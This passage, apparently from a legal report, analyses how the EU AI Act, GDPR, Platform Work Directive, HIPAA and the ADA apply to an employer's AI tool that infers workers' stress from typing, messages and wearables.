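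The Commission's interpretation bans a tool that uses only typing data but not one that reads every message, even though the typing tool would intrude less on privacy. The example firm's current tool uses both typing data and messages, so it is banned if stress counts as an emotion. Under this interpretation, removing the typing data would take the tool outside the ban, but all the GDPR's requirements would still apply.

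### What the Italian authority did with the ban

In its decision on Myndoor, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali applied the ban to a plug-in that estimates stress from the wording of chat messages. It quoted Article 5(1)(f) as a rule the product had to follow, but did not discuss whether the plug-in used biometric data.

The decision supports a ban on text analysis less than it first appears to. Its operative part cites only the GDPR and the Italian data protection code, although PPC Land reported that the formal warning covered likely breaches of the AI Act. The Garante also isn't the main enforcer of the AI Act in Italy, because a 2025 law gave most of that work to the national cybersecurity agency.

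The Garante also read Article 5(1)(f) more narrowly than the wording suggests. It concluded that such systems must not give employers information that AI has inferred about their staff, and it approved of Myndoor's decision to keep workers' individual results from their employers. But the article bans inferring emotions at work, whoever sees the result. If it covers text, and if stress is an emotion, Myndoor's plug-in would be unlawful even without the group report, though the Garante did not conclude this.

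### The argument over text analysis

One argument for limiting the ban to biometric data comes from recital 44, which explains why the legislators adopted the ban and warns of discrimination and intrusion by systems that infer emotions from such data. A wider ban would also cover some fairly harmless software. For example, an e-mail assistant that warns a worker that a draft sounds angry is inferring an emotion from text, but few people would expect its maker to be fined 7% of turnover. Courts also tend to interpret prohibitions with heavy penalties narrowly, because companies need to know in advance what is illegal.

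The argument for applying the ban to text rests on the ban's wording and purpose. Legislators used a defined term limited to biometric data elsewhere in the Act, but chose a broader phrase for this ban. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't add a condition that the article lacks. Legislators singled out workplaces because employers have power over workers, and employers have the same power whether the software analyses a face or a message. The concerns about reliability in the recital also apply to text, since software can mistake sarcasm for exhaustion.

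The narrower interpretation will probably prevail, because it fits both the recital and the rest of the Act. But a vendor that sells a text-based stress tool in the EU still takes a real risk, because the CJEU has not settled the point.

Winning this argument would help an employer in Italy little. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep laws that protect workers better, and the Garante already holds that Article 113 of the Italian code forbids employers from learning about their workers' stress.

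### Whether stress, fatigue and burnout are emotions

Recital 18 of the AI Act gives examples of emotions, such as happiness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents is therefore not emotion recognition. The recital does not list stress as either an emotion or a physical state.

In its guidelines, the European Commission writes that "emotions" should be interpreted broadly, and it clearly assumes that the ban covers stress. It writes that employers may not generally monitor stress levels and that a system to detect burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited". But it also writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Depression is an illness, so a vendor could argue that the ban never covered detecting it, and the guidelines don't resolve this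 conflict.

Under this distinction, the ban could apply to some scores from a burnout questionnaire and not others. In their smartwatch study, Dei Rossi and colleagues modelled physical fatigue, cognitive weariness and emotional exhaustion separately. A smartwatch that reported only physical fatigue would probably be outside the ban, while one that reported emotional exhaustion would be inside it. Cognitive weariness is harder to classify because it is a kind of fatigue but hardly a physical state.

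If a firm argues that stress is a health condition, and so outside the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, it will find it harder to avoid Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers health data. Calling stress a passing emotion instead would bring a tool that infers it from typing under the ban.

### How far the medical and safety exception goes

The article doesn't define a medical reason, but the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly. It rules out detecting burnout or depression in the workplace, as well as general monitoring of wellbeing. Therapeutic uses are limited to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The Commission would allow emotion recognition that helps an autistic employee or improves accessibility for someone who is blind or deaf.

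A narrow interpretation makes sense because, if preventing illness were enough, almost any employer could describe its monitoring as preventive medicine, and the ban would prohibit little. But it also means that workers who would benefit from an early warning can't get one from their employer through typing or voice analysis, even if the technology improves.

The safety part of the exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. Under the guidelines, an employer may measure stress or lapses in concentration where they create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles dangerous chemicals. The measurement must be strictly necessary and limited in how long it lasts and whom it covers. The employer must also consider less intrusive methods and can't use the data to assess performance. A chemical plant might therefore monitor the people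 running a hazardous procedure during that procedure, but it couldn't monitor its accounts department.

The guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if HR doesn't receive the results and they have no effect on the working relationship. The firm would be unwise to rely on this example for the worker-only version of its tool, which is much closer to a digital assistant that measures anxiety from stress levels. The guidelines prohibit employers from deploying such assistants, and Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training.

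The group version has a similar problem. The guidelines exclude from the ban crowd-control systems that gauge the general mood of a place without inferring any individual's emotions, but the firm's tool calculates 1,000 individual scores before averaging them.

### Which permitted systems are high-risk

A system that falls outside the ban may still be high-risk, which means the AI Act allows it only under strict conditions. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, several of which could apply to software that assesses workers.

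Emotion recognition from biometric data is on the list, so the chemical plant's system would be high-risk even though the safety exception permits it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also classifies a smartwatch that monitors its user's mood as high-risk, even if only the user sees the results. People may buy such a watch for private use, but an employer's giving it to staff to track their moods would fall under the ban.

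Annex III also covers software that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including their health. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that assigns patients to stages of a disease based on how they walk. A wristband that labels workers "severely fatigued" could fall under this entry, although fatigue is not an emotion. Under the draft, a system that only alerts a drowsy driver or stops the vehicle is not high-risk.

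Another entry covers software intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, for assigning tasks according to personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. This entry doesn't require biometric data, so it would cover a text-based manager version of the firm's tool. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final choice. The Act exempts some minor tools from Annex III, but not those that profile people, as a stress score does. A text-based worker-only version has a much better chance of staying outside the high-risk rules, provided the employer can't use it to evaluate anyone.

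### What the high-risk duties require and when they start

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data and state its expected accuracy in the instructions for use. These steps would give the example firm some of the information it needs for its impact assessment under the GDPR. The firm must have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. A worker can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

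These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

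The amendments left the ban on inferring emotions in force. They also kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for most transparency duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. So an employer that uses emotion recognition under the medical or safety exception must already tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

Some high-risk tools may be exempt from the new duties for much longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Private companies need to comply for such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could start selling a text-based manager version in 2027 and still be exempt from the high-risk duties in 2029 if it hadn't changed the design significantly. The grace period doesn't cover banned systems, and the GDPR applies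 throughout.

### The stricter rule for platform workers

People who work through apps such as Uber have separate, wider protection. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". Platforms also may not use these systems to infer that state or the worker's health from other data, or to process data about private conversations.

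The directive settles several questions that the AI Act leaves open. Its ban covers more than biometric data, so a delivery platform can't analyse a rider's messages for signs of stress. The directive's term "psychological state" covers burnout and depression much more clearly than the AI Act's "emotions" does. The ban has no medical or safety exception, and it protects self-employed people as well as employees. National data protection authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

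Until a country writes a directive into national law, a worker there generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law.

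Germany was among the EU countries that missed the deadline. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the government was still drafting a law in May and how the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, later pressed it to present a bill in time. A delivery rider in Milan therefore has a protection that a rider in Berlin still lacks, although the AI Act's ban covers both. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

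The directive doesn't protect the example firm's office staff, because the firm isn't a labour platform. Germany doesn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

### Sorting the systems

The table applies the Commission's view that stress is an emotion. The last column assumes that a member state has transposed the directive and that the platform itself runs the system.

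| What the system infers, and from what | Office staff, under the AI Act | Platform workers, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Stress from typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Stress from message text | Disputed; if permitted, high-risk when used to evaluate workers | Banned |
| Anger or stress from tone of voice | Banned | Banned |
| Anger or stress from a transcript of a call | Disputed, for the same reasons as message text | Banned |
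| Stress from heart rate | Banned, unless the medical or safety exception applies; then high-risk | Banned |
| Physical fatigue from heart rate or a camera | Outside the ban; high-risk in some uses | Disputed, because fatigue may reveal the worker's health |

Fatigue is the hardest case for platforms. A ride-hailing company has a good reason to stop an exhausted driver from taking another passenger, but if a court treats exhaustion as part of the driver's health, the directive has no safety exception that would let the company infer it. The company could instead limit shifts by counting driving hours, which requires no inference about the driver's condition.

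Many products combine several inputs, but adding text to a banned system doesn't make it lawful. If typing rhythm contributes even 5% of the example firm's stress score, the tool infers stress partly from biometric data, so the Commission's exclusion for text doesn't apply.

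## Deciding whether HIPAA applies

The GDPR and the AI Act ordinarily don't protect the example firm's workers in Ohio. HIPAA covers their stress scores only if the vendor works for the health plan and not for the firm itself. Coverage therefore depends on who holds the score and for whom, and hardly at all on what the score reveals.

### Who holds the score, in what role and for whom

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The rules begin with a broad definition of health information, in 45 CFR 160.103. It includes anything a health care provider, health plan or employer creates or receives about someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. A stress score easily fits this definition, so the European argument about whether stress is a health state or an emotion rarely matters under HIPAA.

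However, the rules protect this information only when it is PHI, and employers don't hold PHI in their role as employers. *HIPAA Regulations*, the law firm Bricker Graydon's compilation of the rules and HHS's explanations, includes a comment made during drafting that the definition of identifiable health information mentions employers, but the list of bodies that must protect it does not.

Whether HIPAA applies therefore depends first on who holds the score. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a health care provider is a covered entity if it sends health information electronically in connection with certain transactions, such as insurance claims. A psychologist who takes only cash and never deals with insurers electronically is not a covered entity, even if her patients tell her sensitive health information. An employer's group health plan is a covered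 entity unless it has fewer than 50 participants and the employer administers it itself.

Whether HIPAA applies also depends on the role in which an organisation holds the data, because one organisation can have several. The example firm is both an employer and the plan sponsor, the company that sets up the health plan and often helps to run it. HIPAA protects data the firm holds on the plan's behalf, but not what it learns as an employer.

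If the holder is a contractor, whether HIPAA applies then depends on whom it works for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a vendor that handles PHI for the health plan is a business associate even if nobody has signed the contract that HIPAA requires. A cloud company that stores the scores for the vendor is also a business associate.

### A hospital that monitors its own nurses

The definition of PHI, as reproduced by NIST, the federal standards agency, excludes "employment records held by a covered entity in its role as employer". If a hospital uses the stress tool on its nurses, HIPAA binds the hospital and the scores concern the nurses' health, but the scores aren't PHI because the hospital holds them as an employer. HHS tells employees of healthcare providers and health plans that the privacy rule doesn't apply to their employment records but does protect their records as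 patients or plan members.

HIPAA can therefore protect a fact in one file but not in another. If the hospital's emergency department treats a nurse for a panic attack, its notes are PHI. If she later gives her supervisor a doctor's note about the attack to explain an absence, the supervisor's copy is an employment record. The supervisor still can't open the emergency department's notes to find out why the nurse's stress score is high, even though the hospital runs both systems.

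Nurses also write to each other about patients. A vendor that reads their messages would receive the patients' PHI, so the hospital would need a business associate contract with the vendor. HIPAA would protect the patient information in a nurse's messages but not the score the vendor calculates for the nurse from those messages.

### One heart-rate reading on four paths

Suppose a wristband records a heart rate of 104 while a worker in Columbus sits at her desk. Whether HIPAA protects the reading depends on how it was collected.

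| Path | Does HIPAA apply? | Who may see the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys wristbands for its staff | No | HIPAA sets no limit, so her manager may |
| A wellness programme inside the group health plan | Yes | The worker, the plan, its vendor and, on conditions, the firm's staff who administer the plan |
| A wellness programme outside the plan | No, unless the programme is itself a health plan | HIPAA sets no limit |
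| An occupational clinic | Yes, if it bills electronically | The worker and the clinic's staff; the firm usually needs her authorization |

In the two cases where HIPAA doesn't apply, the worker also has no right under it to see her own reading. Other laws may still limit what the firm does.

HHS's *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs* distinguishes wellness programmes linked to an employer's health plan from those the employer offers directly. If a programme is linked to the plan, for example because participants pay lower premiums, information about them is PHI. HIPAA doesn't protect what a programme offered directly by the employer collects. A worker may find it hard to tell which kind she has joined, because both can use the same wristband and app. The plan's documents and privacy notice are better evidence than the programme's name.

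An employer can't always keep a programme outside HIPAA by running it separately. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, applies to programmes that provide medical care. *Workplace Wellness Programs Health Care and Privacy Compliance* (2025), from SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff, warns that ERISA defines medical care very broadly. A step-counting contest probably doesn't count, but a programme in which a nurse reviews heart-rate readings and treats people for high blood pressure very likely does. Such a programme can be a group health plan in its own right if it has at least 50 participants or an outside company administers it, and the reading in the third row then becomes PHI.

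Some workplace clinics charge nobody and send no electronic claims, so they are not covered entities, even if doctors work there. Their duties of confidentiality come from other sources, such as state law and professional ethics.

If the firm employs the clinic's doctors itself and they bill insurers electronically, the whole firm is a covered entity. It can limit the consequences by designating the clinic as its health care component, which makes the firm a "hybrid entity". Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation that such an organisation needs firewalls between its health care component and the rest of its operations. HIPAA then limits the clinic's sharing of a reading with HR just as it would limit sharing it with another company.

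### What the health plan may tell the employer

A group health plan usually has no office or staff of its own. It consists largely of documents, money and contracts, and the employer's benefits department may do much of the work of running it. A single HR department therefore often works for both the plan and the employer, even though they are legally separate.

Section 164.504(f) lets the plan share PHI with the firm to run the plan, but the firm must first change the plan documents and certify that it will follow them. The documents must identify the employees, or kinds of employee, who may see the data and limit them to tasks such as handling appeals or paying rewards. They must also provide a way to deal with anyone who breaks the rules. For electronic data, HHS expects firewalls or other security measures that support the separation between the plan and the firm.

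The firm must also promise not to use the data for employment decisions. Suppose a benefits specialist in Ohio sees, while correcting a premium discount, that a worker has scored above 80 for six weeks. A colleague then asks her who could lead a demanding new account. She can't pass on the score or silently rule the worker out because of it. The regulation doesn't stop the firm from giving her both benefits work and a say in promotions, but a firm that took the rule seriously would avoid that combination, because her reasons for a decision would be hard to prove.

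If the firm doesn't help run the plan, it can generally get much less information without the workers' authorization. The plan may tell the firm who is enrolled, and may give it summary health information if the firm wants it to get premium bids or change the plan.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures* (2018) defines summary health information as a summary of the claims history, claims expenses or types of claim of the people in the plan, with most identifying details removed. A report that the plan spent 14% more on mental health treatment last year would qualify. An average stress score of 64 for the Columbus sales team probably wouldn't, because it summarises model outputs rather than claims. The plan could still release the average if it were properly de-identified.

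The weak point is enforcing the firm's promises, which depends mainly on the plan. If the plan learns that someone at the firm has compromised unsecured PHI, it must notify the affected workers and HHS, and sometimes the media. But the people who would have to discover the breach may work for the firm.

### What a worker can authorize

A worker can permit a disclosure that HIPAA would otherwise prohibit by signing a written authorization. Under section 164.508, the authorization must describe the information, say who will disclose it, who will receive it and for what purpose, and give an expiry date or event. It must also explain that she can revoke it and that the recipient may not have to protect the information afterwards.

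For example, she might authorize the plan's vendor to send her manager her scores from January to March so that they can discuss her workload. Once the manager has the scores, HIPAA no longer protects them. Revoking the authorization stops further disclosures but doesn't get the earlier scores back.

A health plan generally can't make a worker's enrolment or benefits depend on her signing an authorization to disclose her health information. A clinic normally can't make treatment depend on it either, except for examinations done only to produce a report for someone else. For example, if her employer sends her for a fitness-for-duty examination, the doctor may refuse to examine her unless she authorizes sending the report to the employer.

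These limits apply to plans and providers, so HIPAA itself doesn't stop an employer from telling a worker that she must sign an authorization to keep her job, though disability law may. HIPAA also has no equivalent of the GDPR's presumption that a worker can't freely refuse her employer. A signature that would almost certainly be invalid as consent under the GDPR can therefore satisfy HIPAA.

### What a clinic may report for workplace safety

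A clinic can sometimes report to the employer without the worker's authorization. Section 164.512(b)(1)(v) covers medical surveillance of the workplace, such as regular blood tests for people who work with lead, and evaluations of work-related illness or injury. Four conditions apply:

1. The provider works for the employer or examines the worker at the employer's request, for one of these two purposes.
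2. The report contains only findings about the surveillance or the work-related illness or injury.
3. The employer needs the findings to meet its duties under federal workplace safety law, mine safety law or a similar state law.
4. The provider gives the worker written notice of the disclosure, or posts the notice at the worksite if the examination takes place there.

Stress scores don't meet the third condition in nearly every office, because no federal safety standard requires employers to monitor office workers' stress. Under the rules on recording illnesses (29 CFR 1904.5), an employer doesn't treat a mental illness as work-related unless the worker voluntarily provides an opinion from a suitably qualified health professional that it is. A clinic therefore can't justify sending the firm a burnout score by claiming that the firm needs it for its injury log.

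HHS also notes that employers generally don't order pre-placement physicals, drug tests or fitness-for-duty examinations for these purposes, so the clinic normally needs an authorization to report the results. The National Law Review mentions another exception, for disclosures necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. That exception could apply when a patient describes a plan to hurt a colleague, but not on the basis of a score of 91 from software that is often wrong.

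### Whether a vendor may train models on plan data

Vendors have reason to want the plan's data because they need members' readings and questionnaire answers to improve their models. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces the basic rule that a business associate may use PHI only as its contract permits or requires, or as other law requires. The contract generally can't permit anything that HIPAA would forbid the plan to do itself.

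A health plan may use PHI for its own "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of its services. If its contract with the plan allows this, the vendor could probably train its model on members' readings to reduce false warnings in the programme it runs for that plan.

Training a general product for other customers is much harder to justify, because the vendor would be using the data for its own business. The vendor might rely on a provision that lets a business associate use PHI for its "proper management and administration", but developing something to sell goes well beyond tasks like keeping accounts or fixing faults. Another provision lets vendors combine data from several plans to produce analyses for those plans. It covers comparing stress levels across ten client plans, but probably not building a model to sell to another customer.

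The safer routes are to get an authorization from each member or to de-identify the data, which the vendor may do only if the contract allows it. Heart rates are fairly easy to de-identify, but chat messages are harder because they are full of names, places and recognisable events. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible, but a language model that can reproduce a member's messages may still contain it.

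### Employee assistance programmes

An employee assistance programme (EAP) offers workers confidential help with problems such as stress, debt or drinking, often through an outside company and a telephone line. Whether HIPAA applies to an EAP depends on what happens after the worker calls.

If an employee assistance programme has trained counsellors who treat people, it provides medical care and is normally a group health plan. The exemption for plans with fewer than 50 participants rarely matters, because it covers only plans that the employer administers itself. A programme whose staff only refer callers to local therapists generally isn't a health plan. Many programmes do both, so an employer would be wise to treat all callers' information as protected health information (PHI).

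Suppose the worker-only version of the firm's tool advises anyone who scores above 80 for a month to call the EAP. If the EAP is a health plan, the counsellor's record of the call is PHI, but the score that prompted the call is outside HIPAA because the vendor holds it for the employer. If such an EAP rents the tool itself, HIPAA covers the score, because the vendor then works for a health plan. Managers sometimes refer workers to the EAP after a conflict or a poor appraisal. The EAP would generally need the worker's authorization before confirming to the manager that the worker had attended.

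### Penalties, and why a worker can't sue

HHS can impose civil penalties on covered entities and business associates. Under the regulations published in 2013, penalties ranged from $100 to $50,000 or more per violation, depending on how culpable the organisation was, with a yearly maximum of $1.5 million for violations of the same provision (HHS, 2013). Inflation adjustments have since raised that maximum above $2 million. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of residents.

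HIPAA's criminal penalties can apply to individuals. Someone who knowingly obtains PHI from a health plan without authorization can face up to a year in prison, or up to ten years if the aim was commercial advantage, personal gain or malicious harm. An HR manager who searched the plan's system to find workers to dismiss would therefore risk prosecution.

The worker can complain to HHS, normally within 180 days of learning of the violation, but she can't sue under HIPAA. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held this in *Acara v. Banks* in 2006, and other federal courts have agreed. Penalties go to the government, so a complaint may change the plan's behaviour without compensating her.

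Workers who want damages usually rely on state law. ERISA may offer an indirect route, because it lets plan members sue to enforce the terms of their plan, and the plan documents must ban the use of plan data for employment decisions. An ERISA suit is better for stopping misuse of the data than for obtaining money.

### The argument over HIPAA's narrow scope

HIPAA's scope reflects its history. In 1996 Congress wanted insurers and providers to exchange bills electronically in standard formats, and it needed privacy rules for the data they would share. It gave HHS authority only over the bodies involved in that exchange, so HHS could not have added employers on its own.

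HIPAA's narrow scope also has practical advantages. A restaurant that keeps a waiter's sick note doesn't need a HIPAA compliance programme, and a hospital can usually tell from its own role which rules apply. Extending HIPAA unchanged to employers might protect workers less than they expect. Covered entities may use PHI without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and their own operations, and an equally broad permission for an employer's "operations" could allow a lot of staff monitoring.

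Critics object that HIPAA stops protecting health data when they move to a company the law doesn't cover. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, notes that HIPAA protects the prescription list a pharmacy keeps but not the same list in an app the customer used to find a coupon. When the discount company GoodRx shared users' health information with Facebook and Google, the government had to act under consumer protection law.

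The critics have the better argument about stress scores. A stress tool creates health information that a worker never disclosed and may not know about, whereas a worker who hands over a sick note knows what it says and who has it. The tool also creates this information without a clinic or an insurer, the two places where Congress expected to find it when it passed HIPAA in 1996. A separate rule for employers would address this problem better than a wider definition of "covered entity", because it could forbid employers from using health information in ways that hospitals legitimately need to.

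### New rules and a bill on wearables

HHS has just amended the privacy rule but did not extend it to wearables or employers. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review of the amendments for Congress, they were published on 19 November 2026 and take effect on 19 January 2027. Covered entities then have another 180 days, until mid-July 2027, to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They will have to answer a person's request for their own records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days.

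A worker in the plan's wellness programme will therefore get her stress scores sooner. The amendments also define a "personal health application" as a consumer app that no covered entity or business associate manages. If she has the plan send her scores to such an app, HIPAA won't protect the app's copy.

HHS now expects to complete separate changes to the security rule later, in July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that HHS will adopt only the less controversial ones.

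The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, would give HHS 18 months after enactment to issue regulations for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate's health committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

Several of its provisions would affect stress tools. Companies could collect and keep only the health information they reasonably need, with some exceptions, and would need written authorization to sell, license or transfer it. HHS would have to issue binding rules on how much data developers may use to train and run AI models. HIPAA's safe harbor method would no longer be enough to de-identify data, so a vendor could not anonymize a small team's average just by deleting names and dates.

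The bill might not cover the example firm. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the original version, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, lists health apps, wearable platforms and other consumer health technology businesses as examples of its targets. A wristband maker is an obvious target, but an employer that calculates scores from its own chat system is not. If the authorization rule covered the maker's transfer of readings to an employer, the worker would have to sign an authorization first, although her employer could still pressure her to sign.

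The committee formally reported the bill to the Senate on 4 August (U.S. Congress, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026), which made it eligible for a vote by the full chamber. The House would also have to pass it. If the bill isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

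## Checking the American laws that apply where HIPAA does not

When the vendor works for the example firm itself, HIPAA doesn't protect the stress scores of workers in Ohio and California. The firm must still comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which limits how employers may obtain medical information about their workers. From 1 January 2027, a California law will also forbid employers to use AI to infer workers' emotional states.

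### What the ADA lets an employer ask or test

The central rule, 42 USC 12112(d)(4), applies to private employers with at least 15 employees. An employer may not require a medical examination or ask a worker about a disability unless this is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". Most courts let workers rely on the rule even if they have no disability, so it also helps healthy workers whom the tool flags by mistake.

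The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, defines both terms broadly. According to J. J. Keller, a disability-related question is one likely to elicit information about a disability, and a medical examination is a procedure or test that "seeks information about" someone's impairments or health. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) still allows a manager to ask how someone is, or whether a worker who looks tired is feeling all right.

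The example firm's tool only reads messages and tracks typing, without asking workers any questions. But a tool with a personal model for each worker needs regular answers about that worker's stress, and a depression questionnaire is plainly a disability-related inquiry.

To show business necessity, an employer needs a reasonable belief about the particular worker, based on objective evidence. Corada's *When may an employer ask an employee a disability-related question* reproduces the EEOC's two main grounds, which are that a medical condition will leave the worker unable to perform the essential functions of the job or will make the worker a direct threat. An employer would meet this test for a forklift driver who has fainted twice at work. The firm would not meet it for its Ohio office staff, because it scores all of them every Monday without having noticed a problem with any of them. It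 can't use the scores as evidence either, because it needs the evidence before it examines anyone. The EEOC does accept periodic examinations for some dangerous jobs, such as firefighting.

Even when a medical examination is justified, the ADA requires the employer to keep the results confidential and in separate medical files. The employer may tell a supervisor only about necessary restrictions on the worker's duties and any accommodations. If a stress score is the result of a medical examination, showing it to the worker's manager therefore breaks the ADA.

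### Whether a passive stress score is a medical examination

The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on job applicants introduced seven factors for recognising a medical examination, and the agency also uses them for current employees. The table applies these factors to the example firm's tool and to a wristband.

| Factor | Score from messages and typing | Score from a wristband |
|---|---|---|
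| A health professional gives the test | No | No |
| A health professional interprets it | No | No |
| Its purpose is to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health | Yes for burnout or depression, arguable for stress | The same |
| It is invasive | Not physically | Hardly |
| It measures the body's response to a task, not performance of the task | Mostly not | Yes |
| It normally takes place in a medical setting | No | No |
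| It uses medical equipment | No | Arguable, since shops sell heart-rate sensors too |

More factors favour the employer than the worker, but the EEOC says that a single factor can be enough. The third factor decided the best-known case on psychological testing, the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* (2005).

*ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) describes how Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances, made employees who wanted a promotion take nine tests. One of them contained 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. Three brothers named Karraker, who had all worked for the company, brought a class action. The trial court accepted the company's argument that it had scored the answers for vocational purposes only and that no psychologist had interpreted them.

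The appeals court disagreed and classified the MMPI as a medical examination because it was "designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness" and hurt the prospects of people who had one. In a passage reproduced by AELE, a publisher of employment case summaries, the judges reasoned that the practical effect was similar however the company scored the test, because people with a mental disorder would probably lose promotions. The trial court then ordered the company to remove all the scores from its premises and ignore them in employment decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The brothers' separate claim that they had been denied promotions failed.

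Similar reasoning supports the argument that a stress score is an examination. A vendor that fits its model to a burnout questionnaire and advertises early detection has designed the tool to reveal something about mental health. Managers who see the scores will tend to pass over people with depression or an anxiety disorder, whatever the firm intended. It shouldn't help the firm that the worker takes no test, because workers can't object to an examination they don't know about.

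The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Ohio's federal courts, has also read the term "medical examination" broadly. In *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority* (2012), an ambulance service told an emergency medical technician that she had to attend counselling to keep her job. The court held that a jury could find the counselling to be a medical examination because it was likely to explore whether she had a mental illness.

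The employer can answer that *Karraker* did not restrict ordinary personality tests. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on employee benefits, quotes the judges' contrast between the MMPI's scales for depression, paranoia and mania and traits such as whether someone "is comfortable in a fast-paced office". A score that shows who is struggling with deadlines seems closer to a measure of such traits. The EEOC has also written that stress is not automatically a mental impairment, and typing speed measures how someone performs a task. One factor in the checklist in *Personality Testing* (2006), an article by the law firm Thompson Coe, is whether a test measures performance or only the psychological response to performing. A stress tool measures performance to estimate the psychological response, so this factor doesn't settle the matter.

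Courts have also been more lenient about testing for some jobs. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post from a University of Michigan law journal, describes a split between the Seventh Circuit and the Eighth, which had upheld the use of the MMPI on a police applicant. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because the Eighth Circuit relied on the demands of police work, which do not apply to running a furniture store.

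No appeals court appears to have ruled on passive monitoring. Most courts would probably treat a tool sold to detect burnout or depression as a medical examination, but one that reports only "stress this week" has a real chance of not counting as one. A wristband weakens the employer's position because it measures the body's responses.

In a December 2024 fact sheet on wearables, the EEOC warned that employers who use devices to collect data on workers' physical or mental condition may be conducting medical examinations. Its examples included blood pressure monitors, eye trackers and EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. The agency took the fact sheet off its website in early 2025, after the change of administration, so it doesn't show what the agency would enforce now. But the fact sheet never bound the courts, and the ADA's wording and the seven factors haven't changed, so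 a worker's lawyer can still argue that collecting such data is a medical examination.

### When a health programme is voluntary

The ADA has an exception for voluntary medical examinations that are part of an employee health programme. This exception could cover the worker-only version in Ohio if workers choose to switch it on, but not if the firm scores everyone by default.

It is unclear how much an employer may pay people to join a wellness programme. In 2016 the EEOC issued rules allowing rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of health insurance for one person. If that insurance cost $6,000 a year, a worker who refused could lose $1,800. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued, arguing that many people couldn't afford to refuse.

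In August 2017 a federal court in Washington, DC, ruled for AARP because the EEOC had never properly explained why a programme with a 30% incentive was voluntary. The court did not find that the incentive was coercive. It later struck out the incentive rules, with effect from the start of 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only token gifts, such as a water bottle, for many programmes, but it withdrew the proposal the following month.

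That left employers with a requirement that participation be "voluntary" but no numerical limit on rewards or penalties. Yale University charged some employees $25 a week for staying out of its wellness programme, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $1.29 million to settle their lawsuit. A settlement sets no precedent, but the example firm would be unwise to charge workers for declining a stress score.

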